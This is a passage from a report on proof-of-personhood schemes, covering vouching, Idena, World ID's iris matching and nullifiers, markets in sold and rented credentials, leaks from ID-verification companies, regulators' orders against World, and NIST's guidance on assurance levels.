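| Simultaneous events (Idena, pseudonym parties) | Nobody can attend two events at once | Paying others to attend | Idena: several thousand in 2022; no large series of parties |

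Adler and colleagues collected the figures for Proof of Humanity and Idena, and newer ones are hard to find.

Government records can serve as a starting point because states already try to give each person one identity. In *Clear Human Web*, Porcelli (2026) explains how the EU wallet could supply proof of personhood. EU rules require the identity data in a wallet to be unique within the member state. The user would present this data to an issuer once per period and receive *k* anonymous tokens, each of which would open one session on any site that trusts the issuer.

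The issuer uses a blind signature to sign these tokens without seeing them. In simplified form, the user's browser picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends *m* × *rᵉ*, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this to its private power *d*, which turns *rᵉ* back into *r*, and returns *mᵈ* × *r*. The browser divides by *r* to get *mᵈ*, a valid signature on *m*. When a site later receives the token, the issuer can't tell whose it was.

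Porcelli acknowledges that the limit of *k* tokens can't yet be enforced. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but the current design lets users delete that pseudonym and make another, which would bring another *k* tokens. The wallet's technical framework still includes a requirement for pseudonyms with a fixed limit, but the current design doesn't support them. Uniqueness also holds only within each country, so someone who can get a wallet in two countries might count as two people.

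**Vouching** schemes rely on existing members instead of a government to confirm that someone is a real person. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews schemes that use voting, vouching and interpretation to avoid depending on a central authority. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) briefly describes two of the better-known ones: BrightID, which analyses a map of who is connected to whom, and Proof of Humanity, in which members vouch for newcomers.

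People who know Pratt can easily confirm that he exists, but it is much harder for them to know whether he has enrolled elsewhere. His cycling club and his former colleagues might each vouch for him in good faith, giving him two credentials. A dishonest group could vouch for people who don't exist. If members meet only on screen, they also have to recognise generated faces, and *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes peer-to-peer validation as vulnerable to deepfakes for this reason. Adler and colleagues suggest adding a biometric check, but many people join vouching schemes to avoid one.

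**Simultaneous events** rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. The computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed "pseudonym parties" in 2008. People gather in an enclosed space, the organisers close the entrances, and each person receives one token on the way out. Other cities hold their parties at the same moment, so nobody can collect two. A generated face is useless at such an event, but corrupt organisers could hand out extra tokens, and people could attend for pay and give their tokens away. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) compares the idea with its rivals on inclusion, equality, security and privacy. He is judging his own proposal, and he concedes that the analysis is subjective in many ways.

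Idena, a blockchain project launched in 2019, moved the event online. Every one to three weeks, all members log in at the same time and have two minutes to solve six puzzles, each by choosing the order of photographs that tells a sensible story. Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that an unusually quick person could maintain two or three accounts at most.

They also found that no bots managed to create accounts between August 2019 and May 2022, but that finding is badly out of date. Porcelli cites a program that passes a standard image CAPTCHA in no more attempts than a person needs, and current AI models could probably solve Idena's puzzles too. Once software can solve them, the timing of the tests no longer limits anyone, because one person can run a hundred copies of the software at once.

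### The arithmetic of 18 million irises

A biometric scheme has to be far more accurate than a selfie check. A bank matching a selfie to a passport portrait makes one comparison, but an issuer checking whether somebody has enrolled before must compare them with everyone already enrolled. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) calls these 1:1 and 1:N matching.

Suppose 18 million people have enrolled and the system has a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit NIST sets for comparing a face with one reference. A newcomer compared with all of them would falsely match about 1,800 people, so the issuer would have to turn away almost everyone. To keep false matches to one per thousand newcomers, the rate would have to be 1 in 18 billion (18 million × 1,000).

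Even at this rate, about 9,000 honest people would match a stranger as the scheme grew from nothing to 18 million members, because the average newcomer would be compared with a database half that size. If membership reached a billion and the rate stayed the same, about one newcomer in 18 would match a stranger.

Irises contain enough detail to make such rates possible. *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005), by the Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman, used 632,500 iris images from a border-control programme in the Middle East. With reasonable thresholds, the false match rate was below 1 in 200 billion. At that rate, if each newcomer were checked against 18 million enrolled eyes, there would be fewer than one false match per 11,000 newcomers.

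Another Cambridge paper, *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches*, warns against multiplying any quoted false match rate by the size of the database. Operators of iris systems can tighten the threshold slightly as the database grows, which sharply reduces false matches, so a quoted rate may already account for database size. The calculations above assume a fixed threshold.

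A tighter threshold also makes the system miss more people who have enrolled before. In NIST's iris results of March 2026, one developer's software searched for matches among 500,000 people using a single eye. It missed 1.2% of those enrolled when set to raise a false alarm in one search in 100, and 11.3% when set to one in 1,000. In a 2018 NIST evaluation, the best software for one-to-one matching missed 0.57% of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, which is 180,000 times higher than 1 in 18 billion.

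Using both eyes can reduce either false matches or missed duplicates, depending on the rule. World's white paper, in a copy published by World DAO, considers two. Under the AND rule, the system reports a duplicate only if both eyes match. If errors in the two eyes were independent, a false match rate of about 1 in 134,000 per eye would be enough to reach a combined rate of 1 in 18 billion. But a miss rate of 1% per eye would rise to about 2%, and a cheat would have to disguise only one eye. Under the OR rule, one matching eye is enough. The same miss rate would fall to about 1 in 10,000, but false matches would roughly double.

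World's *IRIS Performance Card* reports that its software misses significantly fewer true matches than other open-source programs at the same false match rate, and does about as well as the commercial products in a 2005 evaluation. The evaluation's test set has only about 3,000 images, which give a few million pairs, too few to measure a false match rate near 1 in 18 billion. The results suggest that the software is competent, but they are weak evidence of how it performs among 18 million people. World could provide better evidence by publishing how many newcomers it has rejected as duplicates and how many of those rejections proved mistaken.

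False matches harm honest people, but a cheat benefits when the system misses a match and lets them enrol again. Wang and colleagues used a database of faces in which cooperative subjects had changed their appearance, and found that 1.8% of attempts to enrol again went undetected. The result doesn't apply to irises, which are harder to disguise, but it suggests that issuers should limit enrolment attempts and platforms should limit attempts at selfie checks.

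Wang and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no disguise. Pratt starts two enrolments at the same time. Both searches correctly find nobody like him, because the issuer hasn't yet added him to the database, so he receives two credentials. The issuer can prevent this by discarding a search result if the database has changed since the search. The researchers reproduced the attack on a model of another academic system, so their result is not evidence of a flaw in World's.

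### How World ID works now

World, formerly Worldcoin, is far larger than the other schemes. In April 2026 it had about 17.9 million sign-ups by its own count, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Only about 1.1 million were in North America, so most American users of any platform that required World ID would have to enrol first.

For the strongest credential, a person visits an Orb, a device that photographs their irises and face. Software converts the iris pictures into codes. World splits each code into fragments and gives them to separate computers, which together compare the code with earlier ones without any of them holding a whole code. According to Wang and colleagues, the published protocol assumes that the computers follow the rules and that most of their operators are honest. If there is no match, the person receives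 a World ID on their phone. The phone can use the Orb's picture of their face for later checks.

World announced a new protocol on 17 April 2026. The old one tied each World ID to a single device, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. Under the new one, each person has an entry in a public registry and can attach several keys to it, replace them or revoke them. They can also appoint a recovery agent in case they lose their keys, according to Coinlive.

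The nullifiers have changed too. According to the white paper copied by World DAO, a person previously produced the same nullifier every time in the same context. A platform could use it to block second accounts, but could also recognise the person each time they used it. Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) announces nullifiers that work only once, but doesn't explain how a platform would then catch a second account. Presumably each person gets one nullifier for an action such as "open an account", and the platform refuses any nullifier it has already received.

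A user who has "verified with World ID" may not have used an Orb. World also offers a selfie check and an official ID check, and each company chooses which check to require. Biometric Update reports that World ranks the selfie lowest, the official ID in the middle and the Orb highest. The two lower-ranked checks share the weaknesses of other remote checks.

The names of the levels don't help much. World's developer documentation from 2025, World ID's *Verification Levels*, gave a "medium" rating for humanness to a check that the user's device was unique. Anyone with two phones could presumably have passed it twice. A platform that puts a World ID badge on a profile should therefore state which level the user passed. The same applies to World's announcement that people have used World ID more than 450 million times, since it doesn't say how many of those uses involved an Orb credential. (Biometric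 Update gives 150 million.)

### Buying and renting real people

A person can cheat an iris-based scheme without fooling the scanner by paying someone else to be scanned. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* reports, citing the Chinese publication BlockBeats, that in 2023 people in China, where Worldcoin was not operating, were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. World replied that the main problem was the sale of verified World IDs through outside apps. The distinction matters little to a platform, because either way one person has enrolled and another controls the account.

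The trade may well continue. In June 2026 the blockchain investigator ZachXBT argued that a black market in verified accounts had weakened World's original purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*. He also accused World of targeting people in low-income countries with small amounts of its cryptocurrency. Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes a group in Berlin that sought the same currency. These reports are fair evidence that a market has existed, but poor evidence of its size, because none of them counts the credentials traded.

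Pratt could replace his three blocked accounts for $90, at $30 each. A propagandist who wanted 10,000 accounts would need $300,000 and 10,000 willing people, some of whom might reveal the scheme. Personhood credentials are therefore a much better defence against mass manipulation than against a small commercial operator like Pratt.

The best-documented case is Idena, which had a defence against account sales. It locked 20% of each member's rewards inside the account, and withdrawing this stake ended the account's verified status. The seller still knew the key and could withdraw the stake after the sale, so a buyer could never be sure the account would stay verified. The buyer would also have had to pass a new puzzle session every few weeks.

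Ohlhaver and colleagues found that these rules discouraged sales but not rental. Organisers, whom they call "puppeteers", paid people to keep attending the sessions and took control of their keys in return. Rewards of $2 to $14 for half an hour's work every one to three weeks were enough to sustain the business. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, and three controlled about 19%. Puppeteers ran most of these entities, though some were cooperative.

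This evidence is strong, partly because one of the three researchers founded Idena and two hold its tokens, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure. Account rental may be less common elsewhere, since Idena paid every member and most platforms pay nobody for having an account. But anyone who wants to use the accounts for advertising or propaganda can pay the account holders directly.

Every method of checking uniqueness has this weakness, because the person who enrols is real and has not enrolled before. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the cost of Sybil attacks, adds that the guarantees also fail if automated agents can generate the credential.

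### Handing the account to an AI agent

A person can also lend a credential to a program. Pratt could prove that he is a person and then leave Ida Kroll's posts and replies to an AI agent. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who hands a verified dating profile to an agent and tells it to run a romance scam. The credential limits the scammer to one such profile, but the people who match with it can't tell that they are talking to software. Porcelli similarly concludes that a site using anonymous tokens can't distinguish a page that a person fetched from one that the person's program fetched.

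Both proposals allow delegation because it is often useful. A marketplace might accept an agent's offer for a bicycle if a real person answers for the agent, and suspend that person if the agent cheats. Okta, which sells login software, is planning a product that would let services do this with World ID and limit agent traffic per human. World has also worked with Vercel, which makes developer tools, on a step that pauses an automated process until a human approves it.

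Such an approval is better evidence of human involvement than a proof given once at sign-up, though people may approve requests without reading them. A platform that wants its users to write their own posts has to make that a rule and look for breaches. Adler and colleagues suggest watching for accounts that are active at all hours, but Pratt can set his agent to be active only during office hours.

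### Defences against selling and lending

World's Face Auth compares a new selfie with the face picture from the Orb, which should stop a buyer who has only the seller's key. The comparison is one-to-one, so it doesn't need the very high accuracy that enrolment does. However, the check runs on the user's own phone, and according to the white paper, as copied by World DAO, World can't be sure that the phone is running the right software or that the camera input is real. A buyer could try to inject generated video of the seller, who has an incentive to supply good pictures for it.

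Wang and colleagues describe a separate draft design in which protected hardware in the cloud makes the comparison and ties the result to the credential and a fresh challenge. A modified phone could then no longer fake the result, but it might still send false video. Face images would also have to leave the phone. Neither version stops someone who willingly lends a credential, because that person can pass every new selfie check.

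Being able to recover a World ID can discourage sales, much as Idena's stake does. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that people could return to an Orb, get a new World ID and cancel the old one. A buyer could therefore lose the ID at any time, at least if the seller lives near an Orb. But the new protocol may make lending easier. If a person can attach several keys to an ID, a lender could presumably add the borrower's phone and remove it when the payments stop.

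Recovery must also preserve bans. If a new key produced new nullifiers, someone banned from Plaza could claim to have lost his phone and rejoin as a new user. Adler and colleagues warn that reissuing credentials too easily weakens the limit of one per person. Issuers can avoid this by deriving nullifiers from something that stays the same when the key changes, but they then have to protect it for years.

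Limits on use still help when these defences fail. In Porcelli's scheme, anything a person rents out comes from their own allowance. If the allowance is one account per site, a person who rents out their Plaza account can't use Plaza themselves. That should raise the rental price on popular platforms, but it won't on sites the owner never visits.

Short expiry dates also have mixed effects. If a credential lapses every month, the buyer must go back to the seller, who can refuse or ask for more money. But the repeat sales give the seller a regular income, as Idena's puppets had.

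### One face, one name and one account

Tinder's use of World ID shows the limits of proof of personhood. After a pilot in Japan, the dating app extended the scheme to other markets, including the United States, in April 2026. Users who verify at an Orb and connect their account get a "verified human" badge and, for a limited time, five free profile promotions. Because Tinder requires Orb verification, the badge is good evidence that a living person enrolled. If Tinder also checks nullifiers, it can limit that person to one badged profile.

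World's announcement doesn't mention comparing the profile's photos with the Orb's picture of the user's face. Without that comparison, someone could verify honestly and still use a generated face in their profile. Tinder may check photos in some other way, but the World ID badge wouldn't be evidence that it had.

Zoom's version does test the face, by comparing the signed picture from the Orb, a live selfie on the participant's phone and the video that others in the meeting see. If a fraudster joined with his own World ID and swapped in a finance director's face, the video would not match his Orb picture. The check might well have exposed the fake colleagues in the Hong Kong fraud, if the company had required it.

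It would not have established their names, because an Orb does not record names. The fraudster could have appeared with his own face above the finance director's name, and all three pictures would have matched. The Worldcoin Foundation describes the result as confirming the person "who is expected", but that is true only if the host already knows the director's face or has linked that particular World ID to the director.

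Adler and colleagues say that a personhood credential doesn't by itself show whether a likeness is the holder's own. They argue that it can still discourage impersonation, because a platform that catches an impostor can ban the credential as well as the account. The threat of a ban should deter people who expect to need the platform again, but it is weaker against someone who needs to succeed only once, such as the Eli Lilly impostor, who needed one account for a few hours.

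On Pratt's platform, a limit of one account per person would remove three of his four nutrition experts, unless he paid for other people's credentials, so readers would no longer see four experts agree. He could still keep Ida Kroll, and her account would carry a proof-of-personhood badge even though the face in her profile isn't a real person's.

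## What does each kind of proof cost in privacy and exclusion?

To get his badge, Colin Pratt sent the platform a picture of his passport and let it take a live picture of his face. The check took a few minutes, but the pictures can stay on a server for years, often at an outside company he has never heard of. Anyone who steals them has much of what another remote identity check would require. Other kinds of proof collect less data or different data, and each excludes some people.

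### Three leaks of identity documents

AU10TIX, an Israeli company, checks documents and faces for online platforms. 404 Media's *ID Verification Service for TikTok, Uber, X Exposed Driver Licenses* reported in June 2024 that the company had left administrative credentials exposed online for more than a year. The credentials gave access to a logging system that held people's names, birth dates, nationalities and identification numbers, according to Malwarebytes' *Driving licences and other official documents leaked by authentication service*. AU10TIX said at the time that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the data, and the researcher who found the credentials shared only enough to prove the exposure. The case is good evidence of carelessness, but nobody has shown that a thief used the credentials.

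Thieves reached users' identity documents at Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. In *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), Discord blamed a breach at 5CA, a customer-service contractor, and said that about 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. 5CA denied that anyone had hacked its systems. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reported that the hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos. For both figures to be right, each user would have had to send nearly 30 photos. The hackers wanted a ransom, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

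The contractor used the photos to review appeals about users' ages, so the people exposed were those who had contested a decision. They had to hand over more information than users who passed without trouble. Platforms need a way to help people whom software wrongly rejects, but an appeals process can also create the most sensitive collection of documents.

A much larger breach came to light on 1 September 2026. The journalist Brian Krebs found a service called Nexus selling scans of more than 153 million driving licences from the United States and Canada (Krebs on Security, 2026). He traced them to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks IDs for car-rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. In its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), IDScan states that an intruder had access to part of its cloud from 4 April to 2 September. *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer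 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company posted the first version of this notice on 4 September and told search engines not to index it.

IDScan's estimate of the damage is far lower than the sellers'. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company told the Illinois attorney general that 13 to 15 million people were affected. Repeat scans of the same licence may explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, each person's licence would have to have been scanned at least ten times.

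Krebs's own search also suggests a higher number. He asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look for their licences, and found nine. The United States and Canada have well over 200 million licensed drivers, so if only 15 million were affected, a random group of that size would probably include one or two of them. His group wasn't random, since several members had rented cars from Hertz, which IDScan listed as a customer. IDScan's figure still looks low, and the company admits it hasn't seen the full set of stolen data.

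The breach also weakens other companies' document checks. Some stolen records include infrared and ultraviolet images, which show security features that document readers look for. Forgers could use these images as templates for licences that pass automated checks. A record with the holder's photo also gives an attacker a face to copy. A licence record stolen from a car-rental desk could therefore help someone get a badge in another person's name.

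### Why the companies still had the pictures

IDScan lost so much data because it stores so many records. Krebs (2026) reports in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* that the company retains every record by default for new customers, and that those on its cheapest plan can't change the setting. Customers have to pay more for automatic deletion. Krebs's own stolen scan dated from June 2025, about ten months before the intrusion that IDScan acknowledges. Either the company still had the scan in April 2026, or the thieves got in earlier, as they claim.

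The problem extends beyond one company. The Industry Group, which tracks makers of ID-scanning equipment, examined 26 vendors in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images of IDs. Its analyst Craig Keefner blames a habit of archiving each scan when the business needs only a yes or no. US law does little to discourage this. Illinois requires cannabis dispensaries to scan every customer's ID but sets no limit on keeping the image. Texas has a one-year deadline for destroying biometric identifiers such as face geometry, but the deadline doesn't cover a photograph of a licence.

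Six members of Congress wrote to five verification companies in November to ask how they secure and retain data. The five included Persona and CLEAR, which check identities for LinkedIn, so the answers may matter to people with badges.

Meta's terms for selfies are also unclear. The 30-day retention limit sometimes quoted for its video selfies comes from Instagram's account recovery instructions. Meta's announcement of Facebook Verified gives no retention period, so applicants for that badge can't count on deletion within 30 days.

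Deleting everything also has a drawback, because the original picture helps a platform check whether an account has changed hands. The platform could instead delete the passport page and keep a mathematical template of the face. The template would allow the same check and be much less useful to a document forger, but it would still be biometric data about a face that its owner can't replace.

### The five kinds of proof compared

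The table describes typical designs. A particular company may collect more or keep it longer.

| | Document upload | Video selfie | Signed credential | Iris enrolment (World ID) | Vouching network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected | Pictures of the document, often a selfie | Video of the face | The items the user approves | Iris and face pictures, converted into codes | Links between members; sometimes a video |
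| Who holds it, and for how long | Platform or vendor; terms vary and may set no limit | Platform; no period announced for Facebook Verified | The user's phone; the platform keeps what it received | Several computers hold fragments of the iris code indefinitely; the phone holds the face picture | The network, or the public |
| What the platform learns | Name, birth date, document number and face, or only the vendor's verdict | The face | The approved items, or only that a statement is true | That a valid credential exists, and a code against reuse | That other members accept this one |
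| What the issuer learns about use | The state learns nothing; the vendor knows which platform asked | No separate issuer | Little, unless platforms share records with it | Nothing, by design | Varies; use on a public blockchain may be visible |
| Can others link activity? | Yes, through the document number | Yes, through the face | Yes if shown plainly; much harder with a zero-knowledge proof | Not through the credential | Possibly, through the pattern of contacts |
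| What a breach exposes | Enough to impersonate the person elsewhere | A face to copy | Whatever the platform kept | Iris codes, if enough fragments leak together | Who knows whom, and perhaps faces |

When platforms outsource document checks, the vendor may learn things that no single platform knows. According to research cited by Porcelli, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that check ages in US states that require age checks. It often collects a person's face photo and government ID along with the site they want to visit, so it could list the adult sites they use. Porcelli's anonymous tokens would avoid this, because the issuer doesn't learn which sites a person visits. A site could still recognise a visitor's network address, unless the visitor hides it with an anonymity network such as Tor.

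Vouching networks avoid a central company but don't necessarily protect privacy better. Proof of Humanity published videos that clearly showed members' faces, a practice *Personhood Credentials* describes as quite invasive. The videos are also good source material for deepfakes of those members.

### What regulators objected to in World

World's iris scans have brought it orders from authorities on several continents. The decisions rest on different legal grounds.

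| Place and date | Main legal ground | Order | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, March 2024 | Urgent powers under the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, after complaints about poor information, scans of minors and consent that people couldn't withdraw | Stop collecting data and block what World had already collected | A court refused to lift the order; in June World agreed to stay out until the end of the year or until Bavaria decided |
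| Hong Kong, May 2024 | Excessive and unfair collection, retention for up to ten years, and poor transparency | Stop scanning irises and faces | World had scanned 8,302 people there |
| Bavaria, December 2024 | No sufficient legal basis for some earlier data, and inadequate rights to deletion under the GDPR | Delete certain data, offer proper deletion and obtain explicit consent for some steps | World appealed |
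| Brazil, January 2025 | Payment may prevent people from consenting freely | Stop paying people for scans | The regulator rejected World's appeal and threatened daily fines |
| Kenya, May 2025 | No adequate assessment of the privacy risks, and consent obtained with cryptocurrency | Delete Kenyans' biometric data within seven days (High Court) | The government had already suspended scanning in August 2023 |

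In late 2025, authorities in the Philippines, Colombia and Thailand also ordered World to stop. World has generally replied that it complies with local law, that people take part voluntarily and that it doesn't need to know who they are.

None of these orders followed a theft of iris data. Brazil objected to World paying people for scans. World could stop paying them, though fewer people might then enrol. Better notices and age checks would address much of the Spanish complaint.

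Bavaria's order is harder to satisfy, and it matters across the EU because World's European company was based there. To stop someone from enrolling twice, World has to keep something derived from every member's irises. If Pratt could have his record deleted, he could return to an Orb the next day and enrol as a new person. World says the fragments it now keeps are anonymous. If they are, the right to deletion doesn't apply to them. The fragments protect against a thief who breaks into one of the computers, but together the computers can still recognise Pratt when he returns, as they are meant to, so one can fairly argue that the data remains personal.

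Spain's regulator also fined Yoti €950,000 over its use of biometrics. Yoti makes a more conventional product, an app that lets people prove their identity from a phone, and halted it in Spain on 10 September 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that existing users can keep the app but won't get updates, and that an appeal could return it to the app store.

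### Vitalik Buterin's case against one identity per person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, argued in a June 2025 essay that even a scheme that leaked nothing could threaten people who use pseudonyms. Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* quotes the essay at length.

A nurse can have one account for her work, another for discussing her own illness and a third for politics. If a platform allows only one account per person, she has to put all three under one name or give some of them up. A zero-knowledge proof keeps her legal name from the platform, but it doesn't stop an employer or a government from demanding to see the account. Buterin notes that the US government was starting to require visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Someone with several accounts can reveal a harmless one, but if the platform strictly limits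 each person to one, whoever is asking knows there are no others.

Nullifiers can make coercion worse. In the scheme described earlier, Pratt's code on the platform Plaza is *H*(*s*, "Plaza"), and nobody can calculate it without his secret, *s*. If the police force him to hand over *s*, they can calculate his code for every platform and, with the platforms' records, find each account he has opened with the credential. With separate passwords, there is no single secret that would let them do this. Porcelli's single-use tokens should also be safer in this respect if the browser deletes them after use.

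Buterin adds that pseudonyms need a margin for error because small clues add up. Singling out one person takes only 33 bits of information, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the world's population. A clue that fits one person in a thousand, such as an unusual phrase, provides about ten bits, so four such independent clues would be enough. AI tools can find these clues in writing style and posting times across platforms. A person limited to one account can't abandon it and start again after a mistake.

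He doesn't want identities to be unlimited either, because a wealthy actor could then buy thousands of them to gain influence. Ideally, he thinks, *N* identities would cost *N*² units. At $1 per unit, three would cost $9 and 10,000 would cost $100 million. But to charge Pratt the higher price for his tenth identity, somebody has to know that he already has nine, which is the problem proof of personhood was meant to solve.

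Buterin's practical answer is "pluralistic identity", in which no single issuer dominates. People might prove their identity with a passport on one site, and with a work history or the word of friends on another. In his view, schemes that allow each person only one identity become dangerous mainly when their market share approaches 100%.

The published replies mostly agree. Evin McMullen, in *Does digital ID have risks even if it’s ZK-wrapped?*, endorses his conclusion, but runs Billions Network, which competes with World and would benefit from a divided market. The privacy task force Ethereum IPTF develops the idea of combining sources. It notes that a passport is hard to use as evidence because a platform that accepts it takes on legal duties and the holder needs a cooperative government. An email address or a friend's word is easy to provide, but people can forge such evidence in bulk.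 Human Passport, formerly Gitcoin Passport, already combines many weak signals into one score. That helps people who lack a passport, though someone who has spent little time online will presumably score badly.

Biometric Update's account includes no reply from World, but defenders of personhood credentials have a reasonable one. Under Adler and colleagues' design, a platform can let each person open three accounts that nobody can link. The nurse could then keep all of hers, and an employer who had seen one couldn't tell whether she had used the other two unless he obtained her secret.

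The scheme in *Cryptographic Personas* (Thomas, Kempinski and colleagues, 2025) goes further by letting members of a community post under as many new, unlinkable personas as they like, while the service can still penalise misconduct without unmasking anyone. This would protect the nurse very well, but it would also let Pratt return as four nutrition experts who agree with one another, unless the community banned this and could detect it. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025), which argues for replacing permanent identity numbers with unlinkable ones, concedes that people have used anonymity tools to distribute child abuse images and move illicit money, and that lists of revoked identities can't cover every real situation.

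Buterin's argument is strongest against a platform that requires a unique credential to open any account. It is weaker against an optional badge, because the nurse can leave her second and third accounts unbadged. But if the platform hides posts by unbadged accounts, she has much less choice.

### Who can't complete a check, or can't safely do so

Roughly 800 to 850 million people have no official ID, according to recent World Bank estimates. Most live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and about half are children. In low-income countries, women lack ID more often than men. These people can't pass a document check or get a signed credential that depends on one. An iris scheme could in principle admit them, though they would still need a phone and a nearby Orb.

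The figure overstates the number of adults a badge would exclude, since many of those without ID are too young for an account or not online. But it omits people whose ID is out of date or in the wrong name, and people controlled by someone who keeps their ID.

Face comparison creates a different inequality because its error rates vary between demographic groups. In a large 2019 study, NIST found that many algorithms made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Rates of wrongly rejecting the right person varied less, usually by less than a factor of three. Software has improved since then, and NIST's guidelines now limit such gaps, but the DHS tests suggest that demographic differences remain.

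When a platform compares a selfie with a passport, a false match makes the passport's owner easier to impersonate, but when an issuer searches for duplicates, a false match locks out an honest newcomer. If one newcomer in 1,000 is wrongly refused overall, the figure could be about one in 100 in a group with ten times the usual false match rate. NIST's figures are for faces, so they don't show whether false match rates in iris searches also differ between groups.

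The other methods can also exclude people. Manual work can wear down fingerprints. Estonia's electronic ID requires card hardware that some people don't have. In app reviews, BrightID users complained that they couldn't find enough people to vouch for them, and that anyone who hadn't named recovery contacts in advance could lose their account for good. A vouching network probably works worst for recent migrants and others who know few existing members.

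Some people could pass a check but would be in danger if the data leaked. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told Krebs on Security that the stolen licences could expose protected witnesses and people who have fled domestic violence. They can move and change their names, but they can't alter their faces enough to defeat modern matching software. A licence scan links the face to a name and often an address. This is an expert's warning, and nobody has counted the people harmed. Such harm would be hard to count because victims have good reason not to report it.

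Dissidents face the further risk that the issuer is the government they oppose. If they present a state-issued credential through a zero-knowledge proof, the state can't tell which posts are theirs, but it can still refuse to issue the credential or revoke it. Dissidents may be safer with a foreign or private issuer, if platforms accept one. An abuse survivor may prefer a government issuer, because her government already has her details and a private company would be one more place they could leak from.

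### What 23 people thought of personhood credentials

People's willingness to use a scheme also affects whom it excludes. For *Personhood Credentials*, Ayae Ide and Tanusree Sharma of Penn State interviewed 23 adults, mostly in the United States and Europe, in October 2024. In interviews of about an hour and a half, participants watched a video explaining the credentials, discussed six situations in which they might use them, from banking to social media, and sketched improvements.

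Government ID was the most popular evidence in most of these situations, largely because people were familiar with it, but not for social media or AI chatbots. Governments were also the most trusted issuers overall, followed by non-profit organisations. But for social media, one participant rejected a government credential as "another layer of surveillance", and some accepted private companies as issuers.

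Participants often judged privacy by what they could understand. One said she would stay with email or traditional checks because she knew what data those companies kept, even though World promised more privacy. Another thought an iris scan revealed less than a face scan, because someone could identify her from a scan of her whole face. Both views are reasonable, but only the second favors an iris scan.

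Several participants suggested regular face or fingerprint checks to stop people from selling or sharing credentials. Others wanted credentials that expire and keep no sensitive details. An issuer can partly combine the two, but regular face checks require somebody to store a reference picture.

The sample is small and unusual. Twenty of the 23 participants had a university degree, about two-thirds had a background in technology, and nobody was over 54. Ide and Sharma recruited people through social media and paid research sites, so they probably missed people without ID or with little online experience. The study is useful for learning people's reasons, but its rankings of issuers and evidence shouldn't guide a platform with a billion users. Participants also reacted to a description and might choose differently if a badge brought them customers.

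### When stronger protection needs more data

Some protection against impersonation requires disclosure. To confirm that the face on a profile belongs to the account's controller, a system has to compare it with the controller's face. World's Face Auth keeps the picture on a phone that the user may have modified, while the draft cloud version is harder to tamper with but has access to the raw face data, as Wang and colleagues point out. Checking uniqueness also requires an issuer to keep some data about past members, because otherwise it can't recognise one who returns.

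Platforms can often verify identity more securely with less data. A signed credential is harder to forge than a passport photograph and reveals less. Authority is even easier to prove privately, because Fennick's signed statement about who may speak for it need contain nothing private about Pratt beyond his name.

Even platforms that still accept pictures of documents can reduce the damage cheaply by having the vendor return a verdict and delete the images once any appeal period has passed. IDScan already sells a mode that stores nothing from scanned IDs, so cost and habit are bigger obstacles than technology. The Industry Group expects vendors eventually to charge for keeping data instead of deleting it, which would give their customers a reason to keep less.

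Inclusion is harder to combine with security. A platform that accepts a passport, an iris credential or the word of three friends will admit more people than one that accepts only a passport, but an impostor will choose whichever route is easiest to cheat. The platform can limit the damage by showing which kind of proof each account has, but it would have to avoid making people without passports look suspicious. A check by staff at a library or post office may serve those people better than a weaker badge.

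## Which level of assurance suits which kind of account?

A platform doesn't need passport data from a pseudonymous film fan, but it needs more than a selfie before giving a finance ministry a badge, because a selfie doesn't show who speaks for the ministry. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the part of the US guidelines on choosing an assurance level, sets out a procedure for deciding how much proof is enough.

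### NIST's risk process

An organisation first describes its service and groups its users by what they can do there. On a tax website, people who check their own returns, accountants who file for clients and system administrators would form three groups, because an impostor in each could do different damage. For each group, the organisation rates the harm an impostor could cause as low, moderate or high. It has to include harm to people who never use the service.

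Some services need no identity proofing, either because they work without personal information or because believing what users say about themselves would do little harm. For other services, a low rating gives an initial level of IAL1, and higher ratings give higher levels. Typical users can commit fraud directly through the service at IAL2 but not at IAL1. IAL3 is for people such as administrators, who may have access to large sets of sensitive data.

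Next, the organisation considers the harm the check itself would do, for instance to privacy or to honest users who give up halfway. It may then change the level, replace a safeguard with a comparable one or add a further one, and it must record its reasons.

NIST recommends tracking, after launch, how many people pass, fail or abandon each type of check, how much fraud gets through, and how long complaints take to resolve. People who give up need to be counted separately because they don't appear among the rejections.

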